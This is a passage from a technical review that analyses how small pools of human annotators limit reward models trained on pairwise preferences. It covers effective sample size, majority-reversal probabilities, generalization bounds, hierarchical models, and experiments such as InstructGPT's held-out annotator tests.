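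Large datasets also have effective sample sizes far below their number of comparisons. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors supplied at least 200,000 comparisons. If ρ were 0.09 and they had contributed equally, those would be equivalent to about 440 independent comparisons for estimating a population-wide rate. Under the same assumptions, the 338,704 conversations from Anthropic's 143 annotators would be equivalent to about 1,600. These estimates apply to a general taste that affects many items, such as a liking for short answers. The datasets hold far more information about what makes one particular proof or recipe better than another.

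Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that no study has directly measured ρ, the intraclass correlation, among RLHF annotators, so nobody yet knows what value is realistic. They apply the design effect to annotators clustered by vendor and working conditions, rather than to comparisons clustered by annotator. With clusters of 200 annotators, one comparison each and a correlation of 0.1 within a cluster, 1,000 annotators are worth about 48 independent ones. Both kinds of clustering can occur together, so three annotators from one vendor would then tell a developer even less than three people chosen at random.

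In the extreme case, every person has a settled preference on an item and repeats it whenever asked. *Judging with Confidence* treats this as a common special case. Each p_h is then 0 or 1, so σ² is 0 and ρ is 1. If three annotators each judge such an item 1,000 times, their 3,000 judgments contain no more information than one judgment from each.

### How often a small pool reverses the majority

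Suppose 60% of the target population have a settled preference for A over B, and 40% for B over A. If three people are drawn at random, B wins when at least two of them come from the 40%. The probability of this is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.35.

If the annotators contribute equally, the Bradley-Terry fit for this pair gives the higher score to the response that most of them prefer. So in about one pool in three, the fit reverses the population's preference. The table gives this probability for larger pools and other splits.

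| Annotators | Population split 55/45 | 60/40 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.15 | under 0.001 |
| 101 | 0.16 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

Going from three annotators to five hardly helps on a question that splits the population 60/40, and even a pool of 25 gets it wrong about one time in seven. On an 80/20 question, 25 annotators are nearly always enough, so small pools are mostly a problem where the population is closely divided.

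If annotators' preferences on different items are unrelated, a pool of three will reverse the population's majority preference on about 35% of the items that split 60/40. The reward model may average out some of those errors as it learns features that the items share. But if the same taste, for short answers over long ones, decides 1,000 of the items, the pool's majority will match the population's on all 1,000 or reverse it on all 1,000, and the chance of a reversal is still 0.35.

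### A bound that counts annotators

Standard results in learning theory bound a model's error on new data in terms of the number of training examples, assuming the examples are independent. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) derive a bound for examples that come in batches, each from one person. They sample m annotators from a population and collect n comparisons from each.

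Their result concerns a classifier c, which here means a reward model together with the logistic formula that turns its reward gaps into choice probabilities. Let L_S(c) be its average loss on the mn comparisons, and L_D(c) its expected loss on a new comparison by a random member of the population. Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L_D(c) − L_S(c)| ≤ (1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

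- W is the within-annotator variance of the loss. It measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to another by the same person, averaged over people.
- B is the between-annotator variance of the loss. It measures how much a person's average loss differs from one person to the next.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails, and g grows slowly as the developer demands more certainty.

The sum W/n + B has the same form as the earlier variance. As the number of comparisons per person, n, grows, W/n vanishes but B remains, so the bound approaches a constant above zero. As the number of people, m, grows, the bound goes to zero at a rate of 1/√m, even if each person makes only one comparison. For a fixed budget of k comparisons, the bound is smallest when k randomly sampled people make one each. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always feasible. They illustrate the theory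 with experiments on language models.

With unlimited comparisons per annotator, the bound is about 0.52 for 5 annotators, 0.07 for 50 and 0.015 for 500 (at δ = 0.05 and B = 0.01). The proof caps the logarithm and divides by the cap, so the loss runs from 0 to 1. If the cap corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.001, a model that predicts 50% for every comparison has a loss of only 0.10, so a guarantee of 0.52 is nearly useless.

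Nearly all of the 0.52 bound for five annotators comes from g, which is needed for the guarantee to hold for any distribution of losses, and not from disagreement among the annotators. If B were 0, so that everyone had the same average loss, the bound would still be 0.49. A normal approximation with the same B gives a 95% range of ±0.09 for five annotators. The two are closer at 500 annotators, where the bound is 0.015 and the approximation gives ±0.009. The proposition is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting the error of a small pool.

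The guarantee also covers only a classifier fixed before anyone collects the data. For a trained model, Proposition 2 replaces the 2 in g = ln(2/δ) with twice the number of classifiers needed to approximate every model that training could produce. If a million classifiers are needed, g rises from 3.7 to 17.5, so the developer needs more annotators for the same guarantee.

Both propositions bound the loss, not the error in the reward. For a comparison that the model predicts correctly, the uncapped loss is 0.007 if the reward gap is 5 and 0.001 if it is 7. This difference would hardly affect the average loss, but training a language model on the scores depends on the gap itself. The propositions also assume that new comparisons involve the same kinds of prompts and responses as the training data, which stops being true once training changes what the language model writes.

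### Giving each annotator a separate term

If the dataset records who made each choice, a developer can put the annotators into the model. Cattelan reviews several ways of doing this and regards dependence between one person's comparisons as the more realistic assumption. A common version, which Mattos and Ramos take from work by Böckenholt in 2001, splits the score that annotator h gives to response y into a shared part and a personal part:

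r_h(y) = r(y) + u_h(y), where u_h(y) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

The probability that annotator h prefers y to y′ is still σ(r_h(y) − r_h(y′)). The model is called hierarchical because it estimates s, the spread between annotators, along with the scores. Mattos and Ramos give s a prior too, a normal distribution cut off below zero.

A separate term for each person and response works well when annotators judge a short list many times over. It is less suited to reward modelling, where most responses appear once. A personal term for a response that the annotator never sees again cannot be told apart from noise in that one choice. To capture a general taste, the term has to be attached to something that responses share, such as their length x(y):

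r_h(y) = r(y) + b_h x(y).

If b_h is −0.5 and x counts hundreds of words, annotator h takes half a point off a response for every extra 100 words, on every prompt. All of that annotator's comparisons between long and short responses therefore depend on one another, as the design effect assumes.

A hierarchical fit pulls each annotator's estimate towards the average for the pool, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the earlier example, where rates have mean 0.5, the best linear estimate of one person's rate puts this weight on that person's own data:

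w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n).

Suppose an annotator picks the shorter response in 9 of 10 comparisons. The weight w is then 0.50, so the estimate is 0.70, halfway between the observed 0.90 and the average of 0.50. If the annotator picks the shorter response in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, w is 0.99 and the estimate is almost 0.90. Shrinkage keeps a developer from reading too much into a few choices by one person, but it barely changes the estimates when three annotators make 1,000 comparisons each.

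The method depends on knowing how much annotators differ, and three annotators provide very little information about that. If annotators' true averages follow a normal curve and each annotator has made enough comparisons to determine their own average exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the between-annotator standard deviation depends only on the number of annotators.

| Annotators | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit |
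|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 1.2 |

If three annotators give an estimate of 0.15 for τ, the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.94. The standard deviation of a rate between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5, so the data rule out no large value. In a Bayesian fit, the prior on s would largely determine the estimate of how much people differ, and so how uncertain the shared scores are. Collecting another 10,000 comparisons from the same three people would not narrow the interval.

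Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, applied a hierarchical model to a real small pool. Eight clinicians rated the five possible answers to each of 57 deliberately ambiguous psychiatric questions, giving 657 annotations in total, and the researchers turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons. Their model has an offset γ and a slope α for each clinician:

P(clinician a prefers i to j) = σ(γ_a + α_a(β_i − β_j)),

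where β is the shared score. Penalties pull each offset towards 0 and each slope towards 1, which shrinks the clinicians towards common behaviour. The slope allows for clinicians who separate the answers more or less sharply.

The researchers also checked where each model ranked the question writer's own preferred answer. The hierarchical model always ranked it in the top three, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranked it lower. The researchers call this "not an ideal metric", and some of the clinicians who wrote the questions also annotated them.

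The slopes stay between 0.5 and 2, so the model gives every clinician the same underlying order of answers. It can correct for a strict or lenient style, but it cannot represent two clinicians who order the answers differently. Lamparth and colleagues also report only single best-fitting values and state that their probabilities do not include uncertainty in the estimates. The model therefore gives a cleaner summary of what these eight clinicians thought, but does not indicate what another eight might have said.

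### Where the single scale saves comparisons

Despite these limits, using a single score has a real advantage over estimating every preference separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) works through a toy example with K responses to one prompt and n labels on every pair. The true preferences follow a linear scale, P(i preferred to j) = ½ + r_i − r_j.

An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair from its own n labels. A scalar reward model estimates each response's score from all K − 1 pairs that include it, and therefore uses (K − 1)n labels per response. The two upper bounds on the largest error in any choice probability, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ, are

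- unrestricted model: √(ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n))
- scalar reward: √(2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / (nK²)).

The bound for the unrestricted model is larger than the scalar model's by a factor of order √K, where K is the number of responses. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the unrestricted bound is 0.19 and the scalar bound is 0.10 for 10 responses. For 50 responses, the unrestricted bound is 0.23 and the scalar bound is 0.05, and the unrestricted model would need about 18 times as many labels to match the scalar bound.

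These are upper limits, so the actual errors may differ by less than the limits do. Formenti and colleagues call the argument heuristic, and it assumes that a single scale describes the preferences correctly. If the population's preferences are circular, the scalar model keeps some error however many labels it has, while the unrestricted model can still converge on the true probabilities.

Even when the assumption holds, the developer needs fewer comparisons but not fewer annotators. The example treats all labels as independent, as if each came from a different person. If three people supplied them all, their differences from the population would affect both models, and the τ²/m term would be the same size with 5,000 labels as with 90,000.

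## Experiments that vary the number of annotators

The variance formula predicts that extra annotators improve a reward model's predictions about new people, and that extra comparisons from the same annotators soon stop helping. Researchers can test this by training the same reward model on annotator pools of different sizes. Recruiting enough people is expensive, so researchers often use programs to simulate annotators with known preferences, and can create as many as they need.

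### Simulated annotators with 13 likes and dislikes

Barreto and colleagues used simulated annotators to illustrate their bound. They took about 61,000 training items from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses, and measured 13 features of each response. Some are superficial, such as length or the share of letters that are vowels, and others depend on meaning, such as the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated annotator either likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible annotators. To choose between two responses, an annotator adds up the features they like, subtracts the ones they dislike, and always picks the response with the higher total.

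The researchers controlled how much annotators agree through p, the probability that an annotator likes any given feature. Disagreement is greatest at p = 0.5, and everyone has the same tastes at p = 1. The default value of p was 0.7. The reward models were built on Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers trained them with pools of 20 to 100 annotators and tested them on 500 held-out annotators.

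The reward model the researchers propose, described below, predicted held-out annotators better as the pool of annotators grew. However, the researchers lengthened training in proportion to the pool, so each annotator always contributed about the same number of choices. Going from 20 annotators to 100 therefore meant five times as many choices and five times as much training. The result agrees with the theory, but it does not separate the effect of more annotators from that of more choices.

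Even the smallest pool, 20 annotators, is large enough to estimate this population's average taste well. A rough calculation shows how much accuracy would be lost with smaller pools. Suppose the differences between two responses in the 13 features are independent and follow the same normal distribution. With unlimited comparisons, a single Bradley-Terry score then weights each feature by the pool's average liking for it. With p = 0.7, its expected accuracy on a new annotator is as follows.

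| Annotators in the pool | Expected accuracy on a new annotator |
|---|---|
| 3 | 58% |
| 20 | 62% |
| 100 | 63% |
| unlimited | 64% |

Most of the loss occurs in pools smaller than any that Barreto and colleagues tested. In a pool of three, the majority has a 22% chance of disliking a feature that 70% of the population likes, so the pool gets about 3 of the 13 features wrong. In a pool of 20, the chance is about 2%.

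The table also shows that no single score can do much better than 64% here, because people disagree. The baseline, an ordinary reward model with one score for everyone, reached 62.6% with 60 annotators, so more annotators could hardly have improved it. The real features don't have equal spreads, so the close match may be partly luck.

### Adapting the score to a new person

A reward model can only pass that limit by giving different people different scores. The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues does this with

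r_h(y) = w_h1 φ_1(y) + … + w_hd φ_d(y).

Here φ_1 to φ_d are d features, shared by all annotators, that a neural network computes from the prompt and the response. The weights w_h1 to w_hd measure how much annotator h likes or dislikes each feature. The formula resembles the hierarchical model with a personal term for length, except that the network learns which features matter and is not given the 13 features that determine the choices.

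Training requires a dataset that records who made each choice. Each choice by annotator h updates the shared network and that annotator's own weights. To adapt the model to a new person, the developer freezes the network, collects a few choices from that person and fits only that person's d weights. This fit is an ordinary logistic regression, so it cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

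With 32 features, the accuracy on held-out annotators depended on how many choices each of them supplied.

| Choices from the new annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The adapted model was less accurate than the baseline after five choices from the new person, but clearly more accurate after ten. The baseline uses no choices from that person. The gain from ten choices to 30 is less certain, because the 99% interval at 30 is ±7.9 points over five training runs.

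The researchers also adapted the baseline by refitting its final layer to ten choices from each new annotator. Accuracy barely changed, to 62.9%. They conclude that a network trained without annotator identities does not learn the features on which people differ. That is plausible, but fitting the final layer's 1,024 weights to ten choices is also much harder than fitting 32.

Another test drew the training annotators from a different population than the held-out annotators. It set the probability of liking each feature at 0.65 for the held-out annotators and varied it for the training annotators. The mismatch reduced the accuracy of both models, but it reduced the baseline's far more, especially as the training probability approached 0.5. At 0.5 the average annotator is neutral about every feature, so the baseline, which fits a single score, has almost nothing to learn. The reward-feature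 model can still learn which features people care about and later estimate whether a new person likes them.

As the pool of annotators grew, accuracy on the training annotators tended to fall, because the same network had to fit more sets of tastes. A larger pool can therefore improve a reward model's predictions of other people's preferences while making it less accurate for the annotators it was trained on.

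### Reward models in place of people

Barreto and colleagues then replaced their invented annotators with published reward models trained on real people's choices. Eight of these models judged the UltraFeedback items, and ten judged items from another dataset, PersonalLLM. In each round, all but one served as training annotators, and the remaining one stood in for the new person and supplied 50 choices for adaptation. The reward-feature model matched or beat the baseline in most cases.

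This is still a simulation. Each stand-in represents the average of many people, so the stand-ins agree with one another more than individuals would. To reduce this agreement, the researchers kept only the items on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority.

That filter puts a single score at a disadvantage. With eight stand-ins, the remaining items split 5–3 or 4–4. On a 5–3 item, the majority view of the other seven matches the one left out in five of the eight rounds. On a 4–4 item, the other seven always split 4–3 against the one left out, so their majority view is always wrong. A baseline that had learned the majority view perfectly would therefore average at most 62.5% accuracy. The researchers expect the reward-feature model to have a larger advantage with real individuals, but this experiment cannot confirm that.

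### Ten annotators against a hundred

In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of human annotators. They used a dataset in which 100 crowdsourced annotators compared clips of simulated robots. From these 100 they drew subsets of 10, 25 and 50, keeping the total number of comparisons the same for every pool size. Each person in the pool of 10 therefore supplied, on average, ten times as many comparisons as each person in the pool of 100.

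The researchers trained several reward models on each annotator pool, used each model to train a robot controller, and measured the controller's score on D4RL, a standard benchmark where 0 corresponds to random movement and 100 to an expert controller. The three existing reward models they tested all did worse as the pool grew. PrefMMT, a transformer, was the worst affected. With 100 annotators it scored 77.4, while the researchers' own model, PrefMoE, scored 84.3. PrefMoE's score hardly changed with pool size, and the two models were about level with ten annotators, so PrefMMT must have lost roughly seven points. Flipping an extra 10% of the labels at random lowered PrefMMT's score by about the same amount.

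A narrow pool of annotators gives a more consistent signal, which is easier to fit whether or not it represents anyone else, so good results from a small pool don't show that small pools are better. Suppose ten annotators all judge a running robot by its speed, and each has a reward gap of 2 in favour of the faster of two clips. The fitted gap is then also 2. In a pool of a hundred, suppose half the annotators have that same gap, while the other half care only about smooth movement and are indifferent between the two clips. The faster clip then wins 69% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap falls to 0.80. If half the target population also cares only about smoothness, 0.80 is the better estimate of how the population chooses, but it gives the controller a weaker incentive to run fast.

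That push raises the benchmark score, which depends mainly on forward speed in these running tasks. The benchmark's designers fixed the scoring formula without consulting the annotators. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether a reward model trained on ten people predicted the choices of the other 90. Benchmark performance could fall while agreement with new people rises, much as accuracy on the training annotators fell in the simulation with 13 features. Yuan and colleagues also report the spread over five random seeds, which does not measure how much results vary between different groups of ten people.

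PrefMoE contains four sub-networks, called experts, that each compute a reward, and a router that weights them. The router's only input is the clip, not who is judging it, so a clip gets the same score for every annotator, and the model cannot represent two people who make opposite choices on one pair. The researchers suggest that different experts capture different annotators' criteria, but PrefMoE's greater stability must come from a more flexible shared reward, perhaps because different criteria matter for different kinds of clip.

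### More comparisons from one simulated annotator

Sun and colleagues varied the number and quality of comparisons in more than 12,000 training runs. They simulated an annotator by adding noise to the choices of a published reward model, whose scores they treated as the true reward. If two responses differ by Δ in true reward, the annotator picks the better one with probability σ(βΔ), where β measures how careful the annotator is. They trained reward models on these choices, had each model pick the best of 500 responses to a prompt, and measured how much true reward the pick gained.

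One set of experiments used 40,000 comparisons and varied β so that the share of wrong choices ran from 5% to 38%. Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of the choices were wrong. With more errors, a simpler classifier did better; it learns whether a response won its comparison without looking at the opposing response. A second set of experiments fixed β at 1 and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000. The classifier beat the Bradley-Terry model at each size and improved more steadily as comparisons were added.

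The theory also shows that careful annotators and varied responses can partly substitute for each other. If the true rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the share of correct choices depends only on βs, and is about 67% when βs = 1 and 78% when βs = 2. A developer who cannot find more careful annotators can therefore get cleaner data by comparing responses that differ more in quality. In the experiments, pairing responses to different prompts increased these differences and led to better reward models.

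These findings concern the number of comparisons and don't show the effect of adding annotators. All the choices come from one source of preferences with independent errors, so between-annotator variance is zero and going from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons multiplies the effective sample size by eight. With three real annotators and an intraclass correlation of 0.09, the same increase would raise the effective sample size for a shared taste from 33.1 to 33.3. The test also uses the same true reward that generated the choices, which is like training a reward model on one person's preferences and measuring how well it serves that person.

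### Five training runs for each of eight people

An experiment with few annotators also has to separate differences between people from differences between training runs, since a neural network trained twice on the same data can give different results. The two can be separated in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), which trained five reward models on each person's ratings and a separate controller on each reward model. Eight people rated clips of two simulated robots. Seven rated one robot and six rated the other, with 100 ratings per person for each robot.

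The five runs for one person differ only because of randomness in training. Differences between people's averages come mostly from differences between the people. The earlier variance formula applies to the overall average, with training runs in place of comparisons.

Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 10 points between people and 10 points between runs. Seven people with five runs each then give a standard error of 4.1 points. Treating the 35 runs as independent would give 2.4. Even unlimited runs per person would leave a standard error of 3.8.

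Kharyal and colleagues plotted each participant's average alongside the overall average, and the participants differed substantially. The new method still learned faster and reached higher benchmark scores than an older one on both robots. The participants gave ratings instead of pairwise choices, and neither method fits a Bradley-Terry model, so mainly the study's design is relevant to Bradley-Terry models. The study again measured performance by the benchmark's own reward, and it does not show whether a controller trained on one participant's ratings would have satisfied another.

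### What simulated annotators leave out

Real tastes are correlated, but a simulation includes only the correlations built into it. The simulation with 13 features draws each like or dislike separately, so an annotator who likes long responses is no more likely than anyone else to like adjectives. Suppose instead that people split into two camps with opposite tastes on everything, and 70% belong to the larger camp. About 78% of pools of three then follow the larger camp and predict a new person's choices correctly 70% of the time. The other 22% follow the smaller camp and are right only 30% of the time. The average accuracy is 61%, close to the 58% for independent tastes. But with independent tastes, most pools of three land within a few points of the average, while with two camps, more than one pool in five does far worse than guessing. Researchers need data from real people to know which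 case is more realistic.

Simulated annotators don't get tired. The ones used by Barreto and colleagues give the same answer to the same item every time. The one used by Sun and colleagues makes mistakes at a rate that depends only on the reward gap, not on how many choices it has already made. A researcher could program in fatigue, but the results would then depend on how fast the researcher made it set in and whether it made choices random or pushed them in one direction.

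Standards also change as people see more examples. In one set of simulated tests, Kharyal and colleagues imitated this by grading poor clips finely at first and merging those grades as the robot improved. Their human participants graded less consistently, using anywhere from 4 to 12 grades and often giving different ratings to clips with similar benchmark rewards. The researchers cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from preferences had been tested on people other than their authors.

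A method can also do well with a simulated annotator and poorly with real ones. Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of learning a reward from 60 comparisons in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. In their main tests, a single simulated annotator chose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and their own method did as well as the others or better. With labels from crowdsourced annotators, none of the five methods predicted the choices well. They attribute this to preferences that fall into several distinct clusters. Fatigue or drifting standards could also make choices hard to predict, and their simulated annotator cannot be used to distinguish these explanations because it has none of these traits.

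## Tests on left-out annotators and different annotator pools

With real rather than simulated annotators, researchers can leave some people out of training and test the model on their choices, or have two groups judge the same items and compare their answers. What a developer can learn from either test depends on who the annotators were and how the researchers picked them.

### Who the annotators were

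Datasets can have anywhere from one annotator to hundreds. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used three doctoral students in computer science to label Omni-RewardBench, a test set for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets of language-understanding questions that had 84 to 380 annotators each. Those annotators wrote questions rather than choosing between responses, but the paper is useful here because it reports how much of the work the busiest annotators did.

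| Data | Annotators | Share from the busiest | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated-robot tasks (Christiano and colleagues) | 1 per task | 100% | one of the researchers |
| Omni-RewardBench (Jin and colleagues) | 3 | 33% | doctoral students in computer science |
| InstructGPT comparisons (Ouyang and colleagues) | about 40 | at least 2.5% | contractors who passed a screening test |
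| OpenBookQA (Geva and colleagues) | 84 | 24% | qualified crowdworkers |
| CommonsenseQA (Geva and colleagues) | 132 | 17% | crowdworkers |
| MNLI (Geva and colleagues) | 380 | 10% | crowdworkers |

InstructGPT's 2.5% is the average share for 40 people, so the busiest person's share cannot be lower. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, with 143 annotators by Chiang and colleagues' count, would come between CommonsenseQA and MNLI.

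When a few annotators contribute most of the data, the pool is effectively smaller than its headcount. If annotators contribute shares s₁, s₂, … of the data, the between-annotator term τ²/m in the earlier variance formula becomes τ²(s₁² + s₂² + …), so the pool is equivalent to 1/(s₁² + s₂² + …) equal contributors. In CommonsenseQA, the five busiest people wrote 70% of the examples. Even if the other 127 shared the rest equally, the 132 annotators would be equivalent to about 10 equal contributors. The same calculation gives about 12 for OpenBookQA's 84 annotators and 67 for MNLI's 380.

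Single-annotator pools have been used since the start of the field. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors for most of their robot tasks, but they ran short of time on two, so one of the authors made the 700 comparisons for each. The authors also made the comparisons for the backflip. They thank four contractors by name "and other contractors", but don't say how many there were in total.

One annotator may be enough when the target is a written standard. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer the clip where the hopping robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. Two careful people following these instructions should give nearly the same answers. The researchers had no written standard for the backflip, only their own idea of a good one.

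Even with instructions, the contractors made choices that worked slightly worse than simulated error-free choices, or about as well, on most Atari games. Their choices often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. The researchers list inconsistency between contractors as one possible cause, along with mistakes and the contractors' uneven pace of work. They trained only one controller per task on human choices, so they could not separate these causes.

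In OpenAI's later project on summarising Reddit posts, the researchers put more effort into getting annotators to agree with them. They trained the annotators, gave them regular feedback and kept measuring agreement. Annotators' agreement with the researchers reached 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves.

To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one person judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, also has one participant per conversation. In MultiPref, a dataset of choices between language models' responses, two crowdworkers and two experts who passed a screening judged each item.

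All three students judged every item in Omni-RewardBench, each time under a written criterion. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid and another 15% because the students' preferences conflicted, which left 3,725. Their reward model agreed with the students' labels on 65.4% of these, counting ties. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.8 points, which accounts for the choice of items but not the choice of students.

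Keeping only the items on which three people agree protects well against careless errors but weakly where the population is closely divided. Suppose that 60% of a population prefers A on an item. Three random people will agree on 28% of such items, and 23% of those agreements will be on the minority's answer. On items that split 80/20, the rate is only 1.5%. The written criteria should help more, since people who like different pictures may still agree on which one matches the prompt.

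### Leaving annotators out of language datasets

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test examples, so the same annotators contribute to both. A model can then do well on the test partly because it has learned their habits.

For each of their three datasets, Geva and colleagues set aside five annotators who had each written a small number of examples. They trained BERT, a standard language model of the time, on everyone else's examples and tested it on the five annotators' examples. They compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size, and repeated this with five different sets of five annotators.

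| Dataset | Average change in accuracy, in points | Range over the five sets | Examples in each test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −16.7 | −23.3 to −12.4 | about 40 to 130 |
| CommonsenseQA | −1.1 | −9.5 to +6.5 | about 40 to 100 |
| MNLI | −0.8 | −4.6 to +2.5 | about 6,000 to 7,200 |

Only OpenBookQA scores fell with every set of annotators. The CommonsenseQA test sets were so small that scores from repeated runs on a single set had a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points, so no single gain or loss on CommonsenseQA means much.

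Geva and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a second test that two of the three datasets have a problem. They held out the five busiest annotators one at a time. A low score on one person's examples might only mean that this person writes hard questions, so they moved 10%, 20% and then 30% of the person's examples into the training set in place of the same number of others. If the questions were simply hard, accuracy should have changed little. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, it rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five annotators. In MNLI, it barely changed. MNLI has far more examples, and its busiest annotators wrote a smaller share of them.

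The examples contained information that models could learn about the annotators who wrote them. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to identify which annotator wrote an example. For the five annotators who wrote the most CommonsenseQA examples, it achieved F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) between 0.76 and 0.91. Adding the annotator's identity to each example raised the model's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%.

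This is only indirect evidence about reward models. An annotator who picks one of two responses writes nothing, so a reward model cannot learn to identify annotators by their phrasing unless they also write the prompts. InstructGPT's annotators wrote about a fifth of the prompts in its reward-model training set (6,623 of 33,207). If they also ranked the responses to their own prompts, the model could have used a prompt's wording as a clue to who ranked the responses. The losses on OpenBookQA also come from differences in writing habits, and the effect of differences in preferences could be larger or smaller.

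*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that people's habits persist from item to item. It uses two datasets in which four people judged every item and explained each judgment. In one of them, the annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers turned each judgment and its explanation into a list of numbers, subtracted most of what came from the item itself, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57% of the time from a single judgment, against 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 judgments.

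A person's pattern is therefore clear across 50 choices but barely visible in one, as one would expect if between-annotator variance is real and within-annotator variance is large. Much of the pattern may lie in how people write their explanations, but the labels also differed. One of the four annotators chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another chose "contradiction" most.

### InstructGPT's tests on new annotators

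Ouyang and colleagues ran the left-out test on a reward model. They divided their annotators into five groups and left out each group in turn, training on the other four and measuring accuracy on the one left out, with three random seeds. The reward models predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the choices of the annotators they had trained on and 69.6% (±0.9) of the choices of the left-out group, a drop of 2.8 percentage points.

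The reward model predicted the choices of a new annotator from the same pool with 69.6% accuracy. This is a good result for that pool, because the annotators agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, so the model did almost as well as another annotator's choices would have. Because the annotators disagreed, no single score could predict all of their choices, and the best possible accuracy depends on how the disagreements were distributed. It would be 72.6% if the annotators were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and 83.6% if they split about 84 to 16 on every comparison.

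The pool had about 40 people, so each group had about eight members, all of whom had passed the same selection. Ouyang and colleagues gave candidates a screening test and measured how often each candidate agreed with them on which content was sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. They also graded candidates' sample answers to delicate prompts, asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge, and made the final choice subjectively.

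The researchers trained the people they hired, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to make close communication easier.

This kind of selection can hide a large drop. Suppose 30% of the screening items depend on taste, such as how much detail an answer should give, and the researchers prefer less detail. A candidate who shares their taste matches them on 85% of all items. A candidate with the opposite taste matches them on 85% of the other items but only 15% of the taste items, or 64% overall. A strict 75% cutoff keeps only the first candidate.

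Suppose that a reward model learns the researchers' answers from the people who pass. It is 85% accurate both on the annotators it trained on and on any group left out, so cross-validation shows no drop. If half of the target population has the opposite taste, its accuracy on a random member of that population is 74.5%. No way of dividing the pool would reveal this drop of more than 10 points, because nobody in the pool has the other taste.

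Ouyang and colleagues used softer cutoffs than this and wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so their screening probably removed less variety. To avoid part of the problem, they also ran a second test with annotators from the same vendors whom they did not screen and whose choices they did not use in training. These annotators preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the training annotators. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT is not simply overfitted to the people who trained it.

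The conclusion is fair, but the test was easy. The training annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. When one response follows the instruction and the other does not, people with different tastes will pick the same one. The test also measured the finished language model, so it does not show how accurately the reward model would have predicted the new annotators' choices between two good responses.

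The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones. This is some evidence against the worry that screening produced an unusually uniform group, since such a group should have agreed more often than the unscreened one. However, the two groups may have compared different responses, and an easier set would raise agreement by itself.

Ouyang and colleagues also changed the written instructions, asking annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. So some choices would have changed even if the same people had made them.

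The annotators in both tests get the same kind of work from the same vendors. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training annotators as mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. They call the experiment with unscreened annotators preliminary and ask for more work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

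Jha, an independent researcher, compared the choices of two annotator pools in an August 2026 preprint. The main data are MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons among responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each comparison on a five-point scale, and Jha reduced each rating to a win for A, a win for B or a tie.

With two people per pool, a pool that splits has no majority. The two experts on an item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so this happened constantly. Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. On 23.6% of these items the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers'. On 9.2%, or about 265 items, the two pools chose opposite winners. (On the other 14.4%, one pool called a tie.)

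If all 10,461 comparisons are kept, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule. A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave results close to the main ones. Its authors and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

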